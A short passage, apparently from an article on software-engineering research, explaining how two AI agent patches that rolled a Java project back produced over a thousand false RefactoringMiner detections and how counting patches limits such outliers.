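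A few unusual edits can have a similar effect. Tian and colleagues found two agent patches that had rolled an entire Java project back to an earlier version. RefactoringMiner reported 1,122 refactorings in them, all false, including 653 for removed test annotations. The other 3,691 agent patches contained 2,429 refactorings. If the researchers hadn't excluded the two patches, the false refactorings would have made up almost a third of the agents' total. Counting patches that contain a refactoring, instead of counting refactorings, would have limited the error to two patches out of 793.
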